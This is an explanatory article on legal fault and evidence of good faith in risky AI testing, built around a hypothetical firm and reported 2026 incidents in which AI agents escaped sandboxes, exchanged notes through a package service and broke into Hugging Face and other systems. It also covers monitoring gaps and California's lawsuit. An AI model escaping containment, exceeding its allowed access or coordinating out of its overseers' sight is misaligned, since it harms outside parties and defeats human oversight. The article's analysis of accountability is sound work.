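# What evidence should show that an AI developer acted in good faith during risky testing

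## What is risky AI testing, and what does good faith mean in law?

Risky AI testing means deliberately running an AI model in conditions where it could harm people outside the test. Most of it happens at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a test causes an outsider a loss, someone has to decide whether the developer was careful, careless or worse. The developer will usually say it acted in good faith. The evidence that should count for or against that claim depends on what the tests are for and what "good faith" means in law.

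### Why developers run dangerous tests

Much of the danger comes from AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent acts on a computer over many steps, running a command, reading the result and trying something else. Developers therefore test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. Some sandboxes are more closed than others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers, some of them without internet access, from which agents could still reach an internal service to install software. Many tasks are impossible without some opening of this kind, but an agent could also use any opening to get out of the sandbox.

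A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. ExploitGym, for example, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block hacking in its public products, according to its technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The filters were off because a test cannot measure how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. Without that measurement, a developer cannot tell how strong the safeguards need to be before release.

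In red-teaming, a group of people or programs called a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, for instance by getting a model to give help it should refuse. If the team succeeds, it has produced a working attack.

Training can also be dangerous, even when the public will never use the model. In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. One of those models later drove the Hugging Face intrusion. Early in such an experiment, nobody knows exactly what the model can do, so it is hard to judge how strong the sandbox should be.

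Risky testing may harm strangers, while the developer gets the results. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, says that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The same strangers also benefit when a test exposes a dangerous model before its release, but they did not agree to this trade-off and usually do not know that a test is under way.

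Blaming the model will probably not help the developer, so the argument is about the company's own fault. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expected legal responsibility to stay with the organizations that develop, deploy or control AI systems, although it thought it was too early to say whether OpenAI had broken any law.

### One test, five degrees of fault

An invented company, Halden, wants to know how well its new model can hack. It switches off the model's refusals, puts an agent in a sandbox and tells it to break into a mock server. The sandbox has one outside link, which staff use to collect the results. The agent escapes through that link, breaks into a firm that schedules hospital appointments and takes the firm's system offline for two days. We can hold this loss fixed and vary only what Halden knew and did.

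Perhaps Halden did everything right: staff installed every update, an outside red team attacked the link for a month without success, someone watched the run around the clock, and the agent used a flaw that nobody had known about. Halden then owes nothing unless strict liability (liability without fault) applies. In California, people who keep wild animals are strictly liable for injuries the animals cause, however carefully they restrain them, according to a standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024). Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities* has a similar rule for activities such as blasting. According to a torts textbook, Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability*, blasters choose the activity for their own benefit and almost certainly know the danger. Both points apply to Halden. But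 ultrahazardous activities are generally those likely to injure people even when done with care, so the comparison depends on how often good sandboxes fail, which is unsettled. If a court accepted the comparison, Halden's evidence of care would be irrelevant to whether it must pay.

Now suppose that the maker of the link had published a fix three weeks earlier, but nobody at Halden had installed it because the engineer in charge was on leave. This looks like negligence, which Justia's *401. Basic Standard of Care* defines as failing to take the care that a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation. Negligence doesn't require a bad motive. The scheduling firm must still show that Halden owed it a duty of care and that the breach caused the loss, two of the elements in the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 400. Negligence*. If the agent would have escaped by another route anyway,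 the missing fix did not cause the harm.

Halden could not clear itself by showing that its rivals are just as slow with updates. This matters a good deal in a young industry with few settled customs. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the tug's owner had still breached the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

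The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025) defines gross negligence as taking no care at all, or falling extremely far short of what a reasonably careful person would do. In an example of gross negligence, Halden put no limits on the link, left the agent running unattended over a four-day holiday, and never opened the maker's manual, which warns against exactly this use. Under California decisions collected in the notes to the instruction, an extreme departure from a manufacturer's safety directions or an industry standard can show gross negligence, but a failure to guard against a dangerous condition typically does not. A published standard for AI testing would therefore give a court a benchmark for judging how far a developer had departed from reasonable care.

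In a worse version, an engineer writes to Halden's head of testing two days before the run to warn that an agent reached the internet through the link in a rehearsal. The head reads the message, replies that the results are due on Friday, and starts the test. This is reckless under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, which defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.

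If the head of testing never opened the message, they could be reckless under one statute and merely negligent under another. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about prison officials who allegedly failed to protect an inmate from assault. To find recklessness, criminal law generally requires that the person was aware of the risk, while civil law generally accepts a risk so obvious that the person should have known of it. The Court adopted the criminal definition for claims of that kind, and the Eleventh Circuit (2024) has since restated it as a requirement of actual knowledge. But civil law is not uniform. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* (2025), an instruction for elder-abuse cases, requires knowledge that harm was highly probable.

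Finally, the head may find mock servers unrealistic and tell the agent to attack the scheduling firm's live system. She then acts with intent, which the *Model Penal Code* calls purpose. If she does not want the damage but is practically certain that it will follow, she acts with knowledge, which the Code ranks one step lower. Proof of a higher degree of fault is also enough for any offense that requires only a lower one. Negligence under the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, so an ordinary slip that loses Halden a civil case would not make anyone there a criminal.

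### Honest, or honest and reasonable

"Good faith" has two meanings in law, and a developer who claims it may be claiming much less than the listener supposes.

In its narrower meaning, good faith requires only honesty. Section 90 of Britain's Bills of Exchange Act 1882, a statute on cheques and similar instruments, treats a thing as done in good faith if it is in fact done honestly, "whether it is done negligently or not". The Ontario Court (General Division) applied this meaning in *Bank of Nova Scotia v. Beaudry (Gil) Farm Supply Inc* (1999), where a bank sued a farm supply company over a cheque that had not cleared. The company argued that the bank had handled the transaction improperly and had not acted in good faith. The court held that any carelessness was irrelevant because the bank had been honest.

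Even the narrow meaning of good faith sets a minimum requirement. Eisenberg (2018), in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law*, argues that a belief held in good faith need not be reasonable but must be rational, meaning it has some basis in reason. A head of testing who believed without any grounds that the sandbox could never fail would struggle to meet this requirement.

The broader meaning of good faith adds an outside standard to honesty. American commercial law made this change in stages, as described in ALI and NCCUSL's *Official Comments to Article 1*, the drafters' notes to the Uniform Commercial Code. Good faith in the Code once meant honesty in fact, with a stricter rule only for merchants. Nearly everywhere in the Code, it now also requires reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. An outside standard is easier to prove. CALI's *Good Faith*, a teaching text, observes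 that dishonesty is hard to show without documents, whereas a banker can testify to what a reasonable banker would have done.

Even the broader meaning does not require ordinary care. The drafters warn that this is an entirely different concept from fair dealing, which concerns the fairness of conduct. A developer could deal fairly with everyone and still forget to install the fix. Lawmakers who want good faith to include competence have to write that into the law.

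So Halden, in the version with the missing update, was both honest and negligent. Someone with an honest purpose can also be reckless, since the head who read the warning may sincerely have wanted to learn how dangerous the model was. Her purpose still matters somewhat, because recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's reporter, who says that a person pursuing a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless. The comparison only partly helps AI developers, because a surgeon's patient stands to gain from the operation and has usually consented to it, while the scheduling firm neither stood to gain from the test nor consented to it.

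### What a written record proves

The engineer's message is a contemporaneous record, meaning one made at the time of a decision, before anyone knew the outcome. It shows that Halden's staff were looking for weaknesses, which is to Halden's credit, but also that the head of testing knew of a weakness. In *Farmer*, the Supreme Court accepted that evidence that officials had "expressly noted" a risk in the past could support a finding that a particular official actually knew of it, if the circumstances suggested that the information had reached him.

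Whether the document helps or hurts the head's case depends on what she did next. Under the Court's reasoning, officials who knew of a serious risk can still avoid liability if they responded reasonably, even if the harm still occurred. If the head had closed the link, asked for a second rehearsal and then gone ahead, the same message would be among her best evidence. *Farmer* interprets the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments and does not govern AI companies, but its reasoning about how to prove what someone knew carries over fairly well.

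Under the Court's ruling, writing nothing down protects a developer less than one might expect. A jury may infer that someone knew of a risk from the fact that it was obvious, and someone who strongly suspects a danger isn't protected by refusing to check. Ignorance is an even weaker defense under an ordinary negligence standard, because the question is what Halden should have known.

When the developer is a company, it can be unclear whose knowledge counts. For example, an engineer may have known of a risk when the head of the company did not. The Court remarked that determining the state of mind of a governmental entity, as opposed to an official, would involve considerable conceptual difficulty, and it may be no easier for a corporation. A record of who received a warning can therefore matter as much as the warning itself.

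### Who has to prove what

Suppose Halden's log of who was watching the run is missing. Which side this hurts depends on who has the burden of proof, the duty to persuade the court on a given point. In a civil case, the person who sues normally has this burden, and the standard is usually "more likely than not", the phrase in Massachusetts's jury instruction *Gross Negligence*. If the scheduling firm cannot show that nobody was watching, it may lose that point.

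A defendant who raises an affirmative defense must prove facts that excuse the conduct. The *Model Penal Code* has one for people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turned out to be wrong. If Halden had such a defense for properly supervised tests, it would have to prove that the supervision was proper, and the missing log would make that harder.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the court must draw from certain facts unless the other side disproves it. California's jury instructions include a presumption of negligence for people who break certain laws and a separate instruction on rebutting it where there was an excuse, both listed in FormsWorkflow's *400. Negligence Essential Factual Elements*. Presumptions are useful because they let an easily proved fact stand in for one that is hard to prove. The EU's AI Act, as Kierans and colleagues describe it,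 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

A safe harbor protects a person from liability or penalty if stated conditions are met. Section 82 of the *Bills of Exchange Act, 1882*, in the Irish Statute Book, protects a banker who collects payment on certain cheques for a customer with no right to the money, if the banker acts "in good faith and without negligence". The drafters needed both conditions because good faith in their Act did not include care. A California statute, which the Judicial Council lists with many like it, is more lenient. It protects an off-duty nurse who helps in good faith at the scene of an emergency, unless the nurse is grossly negligent. Halden would lose a safe harbor on the banker's terms because of its forgotten update, but it would probably keep one on the nurse's terms.

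The burden of proof can also shift within a case. In California, if an injured person has signed away the right to sue, the defendant must first establish that the waiver is valid and applies, and the injured person must then prove gross negligence. Other laws limit how much the defendant must pay instead of excusing them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators at the insurance available to the industry, though Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do.

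### The court, the regulator and the auditor

A court hearing the scheduling firm's claim looks back at one test and decides whether Halden must pay. It needs evidence of what Halden knew and did before the escape, and of what the escape caused.

A regulator asks the same kind of question when it seeks a penalty, but it may also have to decide whether the developer can go on testing. That decision depends more on the present state of the sandbox than on what anyone thought in the past. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Farmer*. When a prisoner seeks an order against future harm, judges consider the officials' attitudes and conduct at the time of the suit and afterwards, and both sides may rely on developments since it began. California's suit against OpenAI, which Katz (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* on 16 November,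 involves both questions because the Attorney General wants civil penalties and an injunction. The state alleges, but has yet to prove, that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. Repairs that OpenAI made after July could strongly affect the decision on the injunction but do little to answer those allegations.

An auditor ideally checks the developer's controls before anything has gone wrong and offers assurance, a reasoned degree of confidence that the controls exist and work. Aviation has long relied on such checks, and Kierans and colleagues describe software standards that require documentation and traceability throughout a program's life so that the authorities can inspect it. An auditor at Halden could ask for the missing log or have the rehearsal run again, while a court must rely largely on the records that survive. The auditor also does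 not know the outcome, and so is less tempted to find every risk obvious. At this stage, the head of testing's honesty matters less than whether the link will hold, but it still matters because the auditor will be relying on documents that Halden chose to hand over.

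## What do the records of the 2026 test escapes show?

OpenAI's position in July 2026 resembled Halden's, since its agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into a third party's systems. Its fault is harder to judge on the same scale, because nearly all the public evidence about its staff's decisions comes from its own technical report.

OpenAI wrote that report after the outcome was clear, so it is not a contemporaneous record. CrowdStrike, a security firm assisting the company's lawyers, helped check the key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, separately assessed the models' behavior. The report is probably most reliable where it embarrasses OpenAI, which it does several times.

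### Warnings before the breach

The first warning came during ordinary training, not a hacking test. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach from its sandbox. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and tried unsuccessfully to get out through the package service, an internal service that agents used to install software. Within a week, agents in separate runs were leaving one another notes there, starting with a request for a missing file. OpenAI calls these notes a message board. On May 26, agents used the package service to reach the internet.

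Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. People at the company had therefore seen the two behaviors that mattered most in July more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI's report does not identify the team or say whom it told. If the news reached the people who planned the July tests, it would count against them much as the engineer's message counted against Halden's head of testing. If it didn't reach them, the fault looks more like negligence, since a reasonable company would probably have had a way to pass it on.

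On June 26, agents in a run of ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

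This is the most damaging part of the report for OpenAI. Still, a network scan during a hacking test can look like part of the test, and the responders may not have known about the internet access in May or the administrator rights gained a day earlier. Any notes they made on June 27 would help to show how much they understood. The notes might also show whether they had a stopping rule, a condition set in advance that requires a test to halt. OpenAI's report mentions none for these tests, but its plan for the future includes something close to one: staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. If a rule like that had covered the June 27 alert, the run would probably have stopped, because the alert was genuine.

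The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and add-ons that could run commands, which meant that agents had taken control of the whole service. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6, the company had a rebuilt version running without the shared login that the agents had misused. It had also blocked the known weak points and reported the flaw to the service's maker, JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through another, previously unknown flaw in the package service.

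OpenAI can fairly say that it responded to what it found. Its repairs were real, three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed, and, unlike Halden, it had not neglected a published fix. But a developer whose agents have escaped must do more than close the route they used. By July 7, agents with a blocked task had repeatedly searched the package service for a way around the block, and OpenAI then put more agents behind a rebuilt version of the same service. In Halden's best case, an outside red team attacked the link for a month before the test. OpenAI restarted within two days of bringing the rebuilt service online, and its report does not describe any attempt to attack the new version first.

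According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize at that time that the message board existed, or how much the agents' communication mattered. But another team had seen the board in use around May 26, and on-call responders had identified it on June 27. Employees collectively knew most of the relevant facts, though perhaps no single person did. That would do little to defend OpenAI against a charge of negligence, because a court can ask why nobody put the facts together. It could defeat a charge of recklessness, at least under the criminal definition, which would require that the person who approved the restart was aware of the danger. The report does not identify that person or what they had read.

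### From the breach to the announcement

Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran commands on 41 units of Hugging Face's live dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several other systems. OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

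On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity inside the company's network. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform, and they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and it published the news on July 21. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the intrusion.

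OpenAI published within a day of the discovery, which is quick and counts in its favor on honesty. It would count for more if Hugging Face had not already had the server name, with which it could well have made the connection on its own. The quick publication is also weak evidence about whether the test was careful.

A precaution that OpenAI already had provides better evidence on that point. Some of its monitoring uses an AI system to read another model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior. Before July, the company focused this monitoring mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, rather than on research runs. It now estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This looks much like the missing radio on the tugboat. A monitor that only watches doesn't change what the test measures, whereas a filter on hacking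 does. However, OpenAI's estimate may overstate how well the monitor would have worked, because the company improved its detection methods after learning what to look for.

OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. That precaution is harder to judge, because a model told to be careful might also try less hard at the hacking the test is meant to measure.

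OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", among them impossible tasks in ExploitGym. ExploitGym's builders had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI looked into this and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The report leaves open the important question of whether the builders' warning reached OpenAI before July. Even without the warning, the company had the log of the May 8 agent, which had responded to an impossible task by trying to get out. OpenAI's later review of training logs found that such probing had grown more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. The logs are good evidence of what OpenAI could have known, but they don't show that anyone had read them in time.

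The public record is fairly strong evidence of negligence, but it neither establishes nor rules out recklessness. The on-call notes from June 27 and the approval of the July 7 restart would probably do more to settle that question than anything OpenAI has published.

### California's lawsuit

In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. At the end of the month, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

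California's suit against OpenAI rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and unlawful business practices, and on public nuisance. OpenAI's practices allegedly endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. The suit is not an ordinary negligence claim or a prosecution for computer crime. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up the profits from them.

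The state also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI allegedly told the state that it had lost control of agents over 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations quite differently, but the order to change practices, and any surrender of profits, may well matter more than the penalties.

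The state has not yet proved any of its allegations. Its main allegation is that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed sandbox without proper oversight. The California Attorney General adds that, in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign suggests recklessness, because the company would have seen it, whereas missing one may only have been careless. Of the public evidence, the on-call advice of June 27 comes closest to an ignored sign, and the rise in probing during training looks more like a missed one.

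California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models in secure sandboxes and monitored them robustly. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, one of those policies was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for managing severe risks, which allegedly called for continuous, robust monitoring. This may be one of the easier allegations to test, since a court can compare the published promise with the logs of what OpenAI monitored. OpenAI has already conceded that it focused its monitoring of models' reasoning elsewhere, but it can point out that other tools monitored the network and raised the alerts of June 27 and July 19.

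The California Attorney General's complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI learned of the breach. The Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alert started the investigation, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. Both accounts may be partly right, because Hugging Face's public announcement came first and its investigators supplied the confirmation. The messages between the two companies from July 17 to July 20 should settle the question. In either case, OpenAI's monitoring had missed the breach for about a week.

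The 80-odd losses of control are weaker evidence of fault than they sound. The figure could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another incident like the one at Hugging Face, and a company that looks harder will find more. The most important question is how many of these incidents staff knew about by July 7, because each one would have made the next escape easier to foresee. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The two counts may use different definitions. A full list, with the date of each incident and the date someone at OpenAI first noticed it, would be much more useful than either total.

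The state says it asked for something like this, but OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, the state sued without having seen any internal messages about June 27 or July 7, and its claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly" must be based largely on what the company chose to publish. That weakens the state's case for now, although the lawsuit gives it further ways to demand documents.

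OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports and had strengthened its safeguards. He said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. A court could check fairly easily whether it had engaged constructively by comparing the subpoenas with the company's replies.

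Pusateri also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. His claim has some support, since METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). But a weakness that rivals share would not clear OpenAI of negligence, just as common practice did not clear the tugboat's owner. If anything, OpenAI would find it harder to call a hazard unexpected when every lab had identified it.

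Pusateri's remarks were a statement to the press, not an answer in court. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, November 23, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". No formal answer from OpenAI and no ruling had come to light by early December.

Bonta was the latest official to subpoena OpenAI over hacking risks, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that press reports at the end of September suggested the U.S. Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate its own probe of OpenAI and other developers. These inquiries could bring out internal records that OpenAI has not published.

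Several other state lawsuits against OpenAI have little to do with testing. Eight attorneys general sued on October 14, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida's suit, filed in June, accuses OpenAI of releasing a product that it knew could harm consumers. Even if the states won all of these cases, the results would show little about how carefully OpenAI runs a sandbox.

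### Escapes at two outside evaluators

OpenAI also lets outside organizations test its models, and two of those organizations had escapes of their own that summer. OpenAI (2026) described both in an August 4 notice.

Irregular, a security testing company, told models to find hidden information in a mock network. It also told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the sandbox had given them access. The made-up name of the target happened to match the address of a real website. A model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and found and used credentials for operating it.

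This looks like ordinary carelessness, since nothing in OpenAI's notice suggests that anyone at Irregular knew the sandbox was open. Two quick checks would probably have prevented the break-in: trying to load an outside page from inside the sandbox, and looking up the target's name. The same environment also produced incidents with other developers' models, so skipping such checks affected more than one test. In Irregular's favor, it paused the evaluations, began repairs and told OpenAI on July 29, and the affected outsiders were also notified.

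The notice gives no date for the break-in, so readers can't tell from it how long the problem lasted. Irregular's setup checklist, if it had one, would also be useful evidence. If staff had no instruction to confirm that the sandbox was closed, the company's procedures were poor. If they had that instruction and somebody ticked the box without looking, the checklist would be evidence against them.

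The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters on hacking. Its instructions specified which mock networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI itself identified this omission as a possible cause of what followed.

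Agents went beyond the scope of the test 19 times. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services, including a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. The other 17 involved another developer's models.

AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. At OpenAI, the alert that led to the agents' discovery came eleven days after they reached the internet on July 8. The written limits on targets are also evidence of care.

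AISI's timing reflects less well on it. It began the evaluation on July 25, four days after OpenAI announced that agents under test had hacked another company. By then, anyone running a hacking test with the filters off had good reason to expect that an agent might misuse an open connection. AISI may have considered the news and decided that its monitoring was good enough, which would have been a defensible judgment, or it may have just carried on with a routine test. A risk assessment with a revision dated between July 21 and July 25 would be strong evidence of the first. AISI also didn't tell OpenAI about the problem until August 3, six days after detecting it.

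OpenAI shares some responsibility for the conditions under which others test its models. After the two incidents, it promised to review how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions. Its earlier agreements with Irregular and AISI would show what it had already required on these points.

### Anthropic's models and the Australian Medicare breach

Four nonprofit organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and lists four other incidents. Two of those four involved Anthropic's models, and none involved Meta's. One Anthropic model allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, apparently about an unsolved murder. Another allegedly got past a paywall to reach the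 state of Georgia's vote count data.

A false tip in a murder case could seriously harm an innocent person, but a bad outcome alone is not evidence of carelessness. It is also unclear from the brief allegations whether either model was being tested. An agent doing a task for a customer raises different questions from one in a sandbox with its safeguards off. To judge Anthropic's conduct, a court would need to know what instructions and permissions each agent had and when staff first learned what it had done.

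The nonprofits also rely on the developers' own warnings about AI. For example, they quote a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Such a warning helps show that a developer knew its work was dangerous in general, but it does little to show that anyone knew a particular sandbox would fail, which is closer to what a court would need to find recklessness.

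The remaining case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The California Attorney General cites attacks on foreign government health databases as evidence that OpenAI's testing and development still threaten outsiders.

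The three-month delay may have occurred because OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, while reviewing old logs, and then reported it promptly. In that case, the main failure was in its monitoring in June. But if staff knew by early July, they waited two months to tell the government, and they also had another reason not to restart the cyber evaluations on July 7. The date of the first internal message about the Medicare portal would be strong evidence of which explanation is right.

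## What do AI laws now accept as evidence of care?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only American law in force specifically for frontier developers. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, while Texas and the European Union have broader AI laws that give some protection to companies that test. Most of these laws require a developer to publish a plan and follow it, and a few protect a careful developer from a regulator's penalties. None of them excuses a developer from compensating outsiders harmed by a test. An Illinois bill would have excused developers from compensating victims of the largest accidents, but the state passed a stricter law instead.

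### California: publish a framework and follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less is not covered, even if it is good at hacking. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

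The framework must address ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and incident response. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for most of them. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so a modest framework could be lawful.

Once a company publishes its framework, it has to follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on severity. If Halden's framework had promised to install security updates within a week, the update that sat uninstalled for three weeks would have broken that promise, and the Attorney General would not need to prove negligence. California alleges that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework. If that document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the state would not need to prove negligence there either, and a proven breach could cost OpenAI up to $1 million, compared with $2,500 per violation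 under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 requires a framework to address only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Halden's accident fell far below those thresholds. But the definition covers potential harm, so a small escape might still show that a company was managing a much larger risk badly.

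The provisions on internal use are especially relevant because OpenAI did not intend to release the model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

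These summaries could be good contemporaneous records, because the developer can't quietly change a copy the state already holds. If OpenAI sent one around the end of June 2026, it might show how seriously the company took the escapes of May and June. But the duty applies to "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessment may have nothing to send.

SB 53 also doesn't define "internal use", so it is unclear how much testing counts. A hacking test probably does, since the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, use and release. But the framework only has to describe a review before the company releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. The first hacking test may well come earlier, when the company knows least about the model.

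### What California's good-faith exception covers

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts any statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

The exception covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable. Suppose Halden's head of testing announces that staff watch every hacking test around the clock. She believes this but has never looked at the staff schedule, which leaves the nights uncovered. Her statement is honest but probably not reasonable. If she had checked the schedule and a colleague had falsified it, the exception would probably protect Halden. In either case, the best evidence is whatever she consulted before making the statement.

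This exception gives a company a defense for saying it was following its framework if it honestly and reasonably believed that, but the company has no equivalent defense for a test that breached the framework. It could only argue that the breach was not severe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the exception among several amendments that softened the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

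Developers must report each "critical safety incident", and another of those amendments limited some categories of these to events that cause actual harm. Loss of control over a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion is sensible, because a test meant to provoke deception has not failed when it finds some. Halden could not rely on it, since its test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But Halden might not need the exclusion, because an escape that only damages computer systems may not be a critical safety incident.

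SB 53 could be more useful for establishing who knew what. Large developers must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise serious concerns. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. If Halden's engineer had used this channel, the company could hardly claim a few months later that its leaders had never heard of the problem. But the process is too slow to stop a test due in two days, and the channel only has to cover violations of SB 53's main requirements and substantial dangers arising from catastrophic risk.

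Complying with all of this is no defense to other claims. The California Legislature wrote that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The hospital scheduling firm could still sue Halden for negligence and quote the framework as evidence of what Halden had thought reasonable. Halden could offer its compliance as evidence of care, but a court might find that the framework required too little.

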